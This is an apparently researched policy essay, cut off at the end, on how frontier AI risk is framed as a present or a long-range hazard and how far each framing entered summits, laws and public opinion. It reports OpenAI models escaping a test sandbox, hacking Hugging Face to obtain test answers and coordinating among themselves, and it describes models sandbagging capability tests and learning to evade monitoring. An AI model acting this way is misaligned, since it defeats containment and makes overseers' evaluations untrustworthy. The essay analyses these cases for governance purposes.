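# Framing frontier AI risk as a present hazard or a distant one: what policy took up and what it left out

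## The two framings and the bodies that received them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have described the risks of these models to governments in two broad ways. The present-hazard framing treats AI risk as something people can observe now and handle with ordinary risk management, such as testing, incident reporting and security controls. The long-range framing treats it as a danger from future, more capable systems, up to human extinction. The same person may use both framings in one statement. Governments have limited staff, money and time for drafting policy, so it matters in practice which framing they act on. This leads to a recurring fear of displacement, meaning that one risk loses attention or resources because another has gained them.

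### One event under two descriptions

*Framing*, by the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives a much-cited definition of framing as selecting certain aspects of reality and making them "more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient here means easier to notice, understand and remember. Entman's example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

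What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programs by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of no deaths at all), only 22 percent chose the certain option. Entman also cautioned that readers bring their own ideas to what they read, so finding a frame in a text, including a policy text, does not show that it persuaded anybody. It is better evidence of which interests competed over the wording.

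A break-in in July 2026 shows how framing works for AI. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service for downloading software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test.

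OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21 as "an unprecedented cyber incident". In that first account, the problem was how advanced the models' hacking ability had become. The causes were software flaws, the safeguards that OpenAI had left off for the test, and the models' extreme focus on a narrow goal. Most of the remedies were computer security measures: tighter infrastructure controls, forensic work, a fix for the flaw, and access to the models for defenders. Alignment, or making AI reliably pursue what people intend, came up in the last remedy listed.

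Others described the same event as an early sign of lost control. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that observers saw it as the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organization Apollo Research, said the hack should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously", since there was no human in the loop and nobody had intended the result. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, went furthest, linking the break-in to the view that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

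Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of high-risk systems, instead stressed weak containment. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment with a link to a download service had never been sealed off. She compared it with nuclear plants, whose operators often physically cut systems off from the internet. On that reading, the event was a familiar engineering failure with a known remedy.

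OpenAI changed its description of the event five weeks after the first announcement. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" and described agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company also added sustained investment in alignment and, when needed, slower capability growth to the security remedies. New facts probably explain part of the change, because OpenAI's investigators had since traced how agents meant to work separately had set up a message board and pooled their efforts. Still, both accounts described the same basic event, and the second made a much wider set of remedies look relevant.

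### Three groups of risk

People in this debate often treat three kinds of risk as one. Current societal harms are those people already attribute to AI in use, such as discrimination, job loss, fraud and damage to children. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to cause serious harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The third kind combines loss of control with long-horizon alignment, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than today's to reliably pursue what people intend.

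*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), issued in November 2023, named all three groups. The signatories affirmed the need to address fairness, bias and privacy, then described risks from frontier models, through deliberate misuse and through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Loss of control and long-horizon alignment are related, but a policy can address one without the other. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and sorted loss of control into three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control ends in human extinction. For the present, Apollo Research recommended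 measures external to the model that a company can take without having solved alignment: limits on where people deploy the model, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do.

The research problem remains open. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September. A government that required better sandboxes would be acting on loss of control, but it would leave the problem Pachocki described unsolved.

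The word "near-term" covers different groups in different disputes. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warning of extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers want technology that serves marginalized communities. In this comparison, the "present harms" that critical scholars stress are surveillance, labor exploitation and racial bias. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are not on the list.

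The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, divided present from future risks differently. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), director Dan Hendrycks gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of "immediate AI risks" and mentioned them alongside the future threat to human existence. His examples did not include racial bias.

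A finding about one group of risks therefore does not carry over to another. Suppose a survey shows that people worry more about losing their jobs than about extinction. That result compares current societal harms with the most extreme loss of control, so a legislator can't infer from it whether voters want rules on AI-assisted bioweapons. Likewise, a law against AI-enabled cyberattacks would be a success for the present-hazard framing but wouldn't help someone who campaigns against biased hiring software. Neither framing has a fixed set of risks. For example, OpenAI's first account of the July break-in used the language of present hazards to describe an event that many regard as a loss of control.

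### Standards bodies, safety institutes and legislatures

Standards bodies publish technical documents that fix shared terms, procedures and test methods. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Committees of experts draft the standards, and national members vote on them. Many of the experts work for companies that will apply the standards. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a related function under the EU AI Act, although independent experts drafted it outside the standards bodies.

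A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Britain launched the first one (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) around the Bletchley summit, and the government told Parliament that its purpose was to build the public sector's own capacity for safety testing and research. Such institutes produce test results, research and advice, and they depend heavily on the companies whose models they examine. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as participants in a Bletchley session on safety testing. Cooperation is often voluntary. Kahn and Forlini describe a US executive order of June 2026 that invited companies to give the government 30 days of access to models before release and expressly created no licensing requirement.

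Legislatures pass statutes, which can impose duties and penalties. Elected members vote on them, but their staff, government agencies, companies, researchers and advocacy groups supply much of the material and argue over the wording, sometimes after the vote. After the July break-in, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, complained in a post quoted by Booth that the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He said the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying from OpenAI and others.

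### Five steps of uptake

A risk may appear in a policy document and have no effect on what anyone does. Uptake is a measure of how far a risk gets in policy, in five steps:

1. Named: a text mentions the risk, as governments did with "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration.
2. Defined: a text settles what counts. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, by Booth's account, companies must disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.
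3. Given a duty: somebody has to act. Kahn and Forlini cite a 2023 US executive order that obliged frontier AI companies to share safety-testing information with the government.
4. Given a usable test: somebody can check the risk against evidence. To measure hacking ability, the UK institute runs models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.
5. Funded or enforced: money or compulsion stands behind the rule. In June 2026, Kahn and Forlini report, the US government put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards of one of them.

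A risk can skip steps or fall back to an earlier one. The Trump administration rescinded the 2023 order, which ended the duty. The export controls of June 2026 arrived although the government denied that it was running a licensing system. When Apollo Research surveyed the field in November 2025, policymakers had no agreed definition of loss of control, although the term appeared in SB 53, in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the EU code.

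### From the extinction statement to late 2026

- May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that made the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. On the page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion.
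- November 1–2, 2023. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the declaration together with the EU.
- May 2024. A second summit followed in Seoul, as the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records.
- February 10–11, 2025. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of sixty signatories, gave its main priorities to access, openness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It also commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed.
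- February 2026. New Delhi held the fourth summit and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted. More than 90 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027.
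- July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own models were responsible.
- September 2026. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked to growing concern in Washington about AI that eludes human control. On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing under the title "Rogue AI". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify, and that Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause.

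## Arguments that near-term framing helps or displaces long-term concerns

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, while others think that rules for today's products will satisfy governments and leave alignment unsolved. A third group expects work on either problem to help with the other. All three positions rest on claims about how governments divide their attention, and writing out the steps of each argument shows which claims need evidence.

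### The distraction argument

Critics made this argument mostly in the press, especially in the months after the extinction statement of May 2023. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements of this kind and reconstructed the reasoning behind them, roughly as follows:

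1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

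For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they have long been in debates about other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used that position to play risks down. Companies also have a reason not to steer discussion away from present failures, because those failures hurt their brands. In 2024 Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took it offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

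Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, but accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

Their objection about causes is strong, but the legislative evidence has aged. California has since passed SB 53, which is aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models, so the veto no longer shows where the state's politicians stand. It also matters that the examples show politicians working on present harms, which leaves open whether they would have done more without the talk of extinction. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.)

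AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems on people, has a different version. In it the trouble comes from a way of calculating. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticized longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions. Their case has four steps:

1. Longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future lives.
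2. In a sum like that, no harm confined to the present can compete, and rights based on dignity or autonomy don't appear at all.
3. People who reason this way have a lot of money and good access to lawmakers.
4. So attention and resources move from concrete harms to imagined catastrophes.

For the third step, they cite $336 million from the funder Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment. They also cite a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They add that companies have little to fear from this kind of ethics, because they will keep making profits if AI stays controllable and profits won't matter if it doesn't.

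The arithmetic in the first two steps works as described, but many people who worry about extinction don't need it. Anyone who thinks AI could kill most people now alive within a decade or two has an ordinary reason to act. Governments already prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without counting the lives of future generations.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A large grant for alignment research shows where the money went, but not where it would have gone otherwise. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on pandemic preparedness rather than audits of hiring software. The fellowship is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Heinrich or his colleagues dropped any other concern.

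Both versions of the argument need a mechanism, and the usual one is limited agenda space. A committee has limited hearing days and a government institute has limited staff, but the space for AI can grow if new worries draw attention away from other subjects, such as farm policy or tax. Bias could then fall as a share of AI policy even as more people work on it. Displacement, as used here, requires that work on bias shrink, or at least grow less than it otherwise would have.

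One apparent case of displacement is the scientific assessment of AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Its first edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it includes sections on labor markets and human autonomy. The stated reason was that a narrower report would complement other work, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Critics will have a good example of displacement unless that panel takes up bias and privacy, which would make the change a division of labor.

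Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments to test what the public thinks, which is a separate question from what committees and report writers do.

### The reverse argument

The opposite worry is that present-hazard framing succeeds too well:

1. Officials prefer risks that they can observe and measure in systems already in use.
2. The rules they write for those risks fit today's systems.
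3. Long-horizon alignment concerns systems that don't exist yet, so these rules don't reach it.
4. Having passed them, a government has less time and less urgency for anything more.
5. Therefore present-hazard framing wins rules and leaves alignment no better off, or worse.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) wrote that proposals such as the EU AI Act "primarily target the immediate risks from AI", which leaves a gap in the governance of broader, longer-term risks. He didn't expect markets to fill the gap, since the organizations building AI don't bear the cost of harms spread across society.

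His evidence only partly fits the argument. The long-term dangers he had in mind go well beyond alignment failures and include manipulated information and destabilized political institutions. The Act also has provisions for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", as Bengio and colleagues note.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, openly recommended that near-term problems displace long-term concerns for now. It welcomed policymakers' shift away from existential risk at the Paris summit. It argued that because resources were shrinking, policymakers and researchers should spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent problems, although the dangers of superintelligence would have to be faced eventually.

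Those reasons depended on a view of the technology that is now out of date. According to the commentary, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research. Someone could still rank present harms first, but would need a different argument.

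The commentary also points to a problem with the reverse argument. Its case for postponing the work rested on a belief that general intelligence was remote. A legislator with the same belief would vote for present-hazard rules and neglect alignment however the risk was framed, so the two outcomes would occur together without one causing the other. To show that the framing caused the neglect, a researcher would have to find officials who took long-range risk seriously and then dropped it because a rule on something else had passed.

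The third step is also too strong. A duty to report serious incidents, or a limit on what an AI agent has permission to do, applies to more capable systems as well as current ones. Such measures won't produce a method for aligning those systems, but they may give people warning or more time.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

This overlap is the basis for a third position, that the two concerns are complements:

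1. Audits, incident reports and tests show how AI systems fail, whichever failure worries the person who asked for them.
2. People who disagree about long-term risk can therefore support the same measures.
3. Experts who act together influence policy more than experts who quarrel in public.
4. Therefore progress on present hazards and progress on long-range ones tend to help each other.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) worked out the second step using an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Such an agreement is suitable when the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that depended on one.

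Stix and Maas give norms for publishing AI research as one example. Some people want researchers to be more careful because criminals could use a new model against vulnerable people, while others fear the open development of very advanced systems. Both sides can support the norm without either persuading the other. Stix and Maas expected similar agreements on disinformation and on military AI, where activists and lawyers with both outlooks had already worked together for years.

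Stix and Maas use historical cases to support their claim about acting together. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left outsiders with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas warned that if AI experts quarrel like this, policymakers may start to treat them as a set of interest groups. A few selected cases make it plausible that unity helps in this way, but they can't show that it generally does.

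Newer proposals have the same structure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes where AI researchers around the world agree, calls on governments to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence for research. Such reports would be useful to researchers studying fraud and to those studying deception by AI agents.

Attention to long-term risk can also help with near-term concerns. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presents existential risk as a good place to begin because it had captivated politicians in both US parties. Lawmakers could then use that interest to close obvious gaps in existing law. If this is right, talk of extinction has sometimes brought attention to ordinary regulation, contrary to the distraction argument.

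Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their own proposal. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it can be too vague to use. Everybody can sign "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but that slogan doesn't specify what developers must do, as a certification scheme with named safety tests would. An agreement that vague would get a risk named but go no further in the five steps of uptake.

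Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues accept that near-term accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think this fails in practice when one side regards extinction as categorically more important, because that side can never treat a present harm as comparable. The objection is strong where people must rank priorities, such as in dividing a research budget, but much weaker for a reporting duty, which both sides can support without agreeing on a ranking.

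A technical problem also limits how far tests can serve both purposes. An audit for racial bias in hiring software compares outcomes across groups of applicants, and the software cannot detect the audit. Frontier models, however, can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Methods that penalize such behavior can teach a model to evade monitoring instead.

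A government could build a respectable testing system for present hazards and find that its results become less reliable as models improve. The staff, legal powers and reporting channels would probably carry over to more capable systems, but it is much less certain that the tests would.

### Policy windows

Timing affects all three arguments. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that have caught officials' attention, proposals that specialists have been developing, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Now and then the three come together and open a policy window, a short period in which a change can pass. To use the window, advocates usually need a finished proposal that they can attach to whatever problem has just come up.

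A policy window that opens after a cyberattack favors people with a draft cybersecurity law. Advocates for long-horizon alignment are at a disadvantage because nobody can yet write the test that an aligned superintelligence would have to pass. They can ask for research money or a pause, or they can present part of their concern as a security problem and try to add it to the cybersecurity bill. Near-term framing could plausibly displace long-term concerns in this way. But Kingdon also observed spillovers, in which success on one subject makes a window on a related subject more likely. Officials who have created a reporting office for cyber incidents may find it easy to extend its remit later.

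In 2021, Stix and Maas saw an opportunity for the whole field because AI policy was young, and its problem definitions and choice of instruments were still flexible. They expected this flexibility to decrease as public perceptions and business interests hardened, so that early framings could lock in later policy. On their account, a framing adopted early may keep shaping policy after the evidence behind it has changed.

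### The evidence dilemma

Officials also want evidence before they act, and evidence is easier to get for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

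The evidence is weaker for long-range risks than for present hazards. Researchers have solid evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity. In one competition, for example, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. An official who applies the same standard of proof to both will therefore act on present hazards first, without having decided that long-range risks matter less. This may be the simplest explanation for any lead the present-hazard framing has.

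In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards, without proof of harm, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies acted voluntarily. A legislature that wanted to require safeguards against loss of control wherever safety had not been shown would first have to decide what counts as showing it.

Evidence can also turn a long-term concern into a near-term one. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. The report was more reserved. It used evidence from before December 2025, mostly from laboratory settings, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for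 loss of control, including the ability to work alone for long periods. It also noted that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The break-in at Hugging Face, five months after publication, weakened the report's judgment that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

Bengio's remark supports acting before the evidence is complete, because a risk that was theoretical one year may be observable the next. But researchers can observe deception in a laboratory without knowing how to prevent it in a far more capable system. Bengio said "I really don't know" when Transformer asked him whether researchers would solve alignment in time.

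### AI as a normal technology

Some scholars think the long-range framing gets the technology wrong and that policy would lose nothing by giving it less room. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning it is powerful, but people and institutions remain the main actors and reorganize around it over decades. According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the story of an all-powerful AI rests on a misunderstanding of how societies shape technology and distracts from more practical challenges.

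*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, uses the example of AI-assisted cyberattacks to compare three outlooks on AI. People who regard AI as mostly hype would consider the danger overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology might expect defensive tools to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. Those who expect superintelligence might foresee autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a radically different kind of regulation.

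The disagreement is largely about speed. If adoption takes decades, governments have time to wait for evidence and correct their mistakes, which makes the evidence dilemma much less serious. But if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, governments that wait could miss their only chance to act. FAS therefore recommends asking anyone with a policy proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect to see it while there is still time to act.

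People with these different outlooks can contribute to the same document. Kapoor belonged to the writing group of the international report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. FAS also recommends measures, such as better testing and early-warning indicators, that should be worth having whichever outlook proves right.

Brookings has also published differing views on this question, which are those of their authors alone. The 2025 commentary treated existential risk as a matter for later, but *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* includes loss of control in a short list of "material" risks that regulators should address first, alongside cybersecurity and biological risks. A risk counts as material only if people can clearly articulate and measure it.

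The Brookings entry for loss of control covers AI systems that take harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight or the ability to intervene. Bengio and colleagues use the term for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that deletes a company's database overnight could meet the Brookings definition even if an engineer could restore the data the next morning. The narrower Brookings wording makes a regulator's job possible, but it leaves out most of what makes the long-range version frightening. The Brookings list also omits alignment.

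### Three claims to test

The arguments above combine three claims that could be true or false independently of one another:

- Present-hazard framing got more uptake. To check this, researchers can count the risks in policy documents and follow each one through the five steps, from a name to funding or enforcement. A lead in the number of mentions may disappear at the later steps.
- Long-horizon concerns got less uptake because of it. This is the hardest claim to establish. It needs evidence that attention or money for alignment fell, or grew less than it would have otherwise, and that the success of present-hazard framing was the reason. Doubt about superintelligence and a shortage of measurable evidence could each produce the same pattern.
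- Long-horizon concerns entered policy by being restated as present hazards. The evidence would be drafts, or statements by sponsors, in which the wording changes from future catastrophe to something current and measurable while the people behind it still have the future danger in mind. Where this happened, a simple count will credit the present-hazard framing with a rule that long-range advocates helped to write.

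## Experiments on the public

The distraction argument depends partly on how ordinary people react. If talk of extinction makes them worry less about biased software or lost jobs, politicians will feel less pressure to deal with those problems. Researchers can check this by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Other experiments are more practical and test what AI campaigners should talk about if they want people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

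### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest direct test. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

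A control group saw no headlines. The other participants read five headlines with short introductory texts, either about AI as a catastrophic risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers realized that this question might mix likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately, but only in the second experiment. "Likelihood" covered the next ten years, and "impact" meant how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

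The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will look positive by luck, so they adjusted the p-values to allow for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
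|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
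| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed level or rose a little, so the headlines did not appear to distract people from those harms.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the best evidence for the distraction argument in these experiments, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The unadjusted p-value in June (0.45) implies that the true effect there probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely. The article's title slightly overstates the finding, which the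 text describes more carefully as no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

Respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if "existential" means extinction, so respondents may not have been picturing everyone's death when they answered.

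Neither researcher argues in this work for attention to only one kind of risk. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argued that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Participants in the earlier experiments also answered questions about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but the article covers only their ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so it can't show whether the headlines changed what anyone was prepared to do.

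### Messages meant to move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The study came from three organizations that want more public pressure on AI policy: the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI risk.

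The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores well if people often pick it as the strongest and seldom as the weakest. A score of zero means that people picked it as the strongest about as often as the weakest.

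Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. The messages about children had the most consistent results, so the theme seemed to work regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The summary of *From catastrophic to concrete* on the Centre for Future Generations think tank's website calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". The detailed results are less uniform, with the theme ranking worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Only three messages represented each theme, which is a small sample. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user doubting reality, pulled down the average for mental health.

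In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the survey result for jobs, because a message can win a forced choice without moving people to act politically.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's poor results to three habits of mind: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The explanation is plausible, and the third habit fits the strong results for jobs and children. But the evidence comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown these habits at work in responses to AI.

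They accept extinction as a real danger. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they think this could produce audits, liability rules and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Because they are openly trying to use present concerns to get long-range ones into policy, they had a practical interest in finding out which present harms work best.

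Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published a randomized, preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about an AI harm, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with one another and are not percentages of people who would act.

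More than a quarter of all participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes only a moment. The overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for.

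The lab also had a practical purpose. In its funding proposal on the grants platform Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". The founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. In a 2025 opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence, the lab had already named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement.

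A reader may therefore question a trial in which environmental harm came first and anger mattered most. Preregistration gives some protection, because the lab had to commit to its plan before seeing the data. The lab also reported a low score for extinction, which must have been unwelcome to some of the AI safety campaigners it set out to help. That low score matches the American message test, which used a different method. The two studies agree less well on jobs, which came first in the United States but well behind environmental harm in Britain. The difference may come from which harms the researchers listed, since the American test had no environmental theme.

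### Longer exposure to catastrophic warnings

A few headlines are a weak dose. Two smaller studies gave people more to take in.

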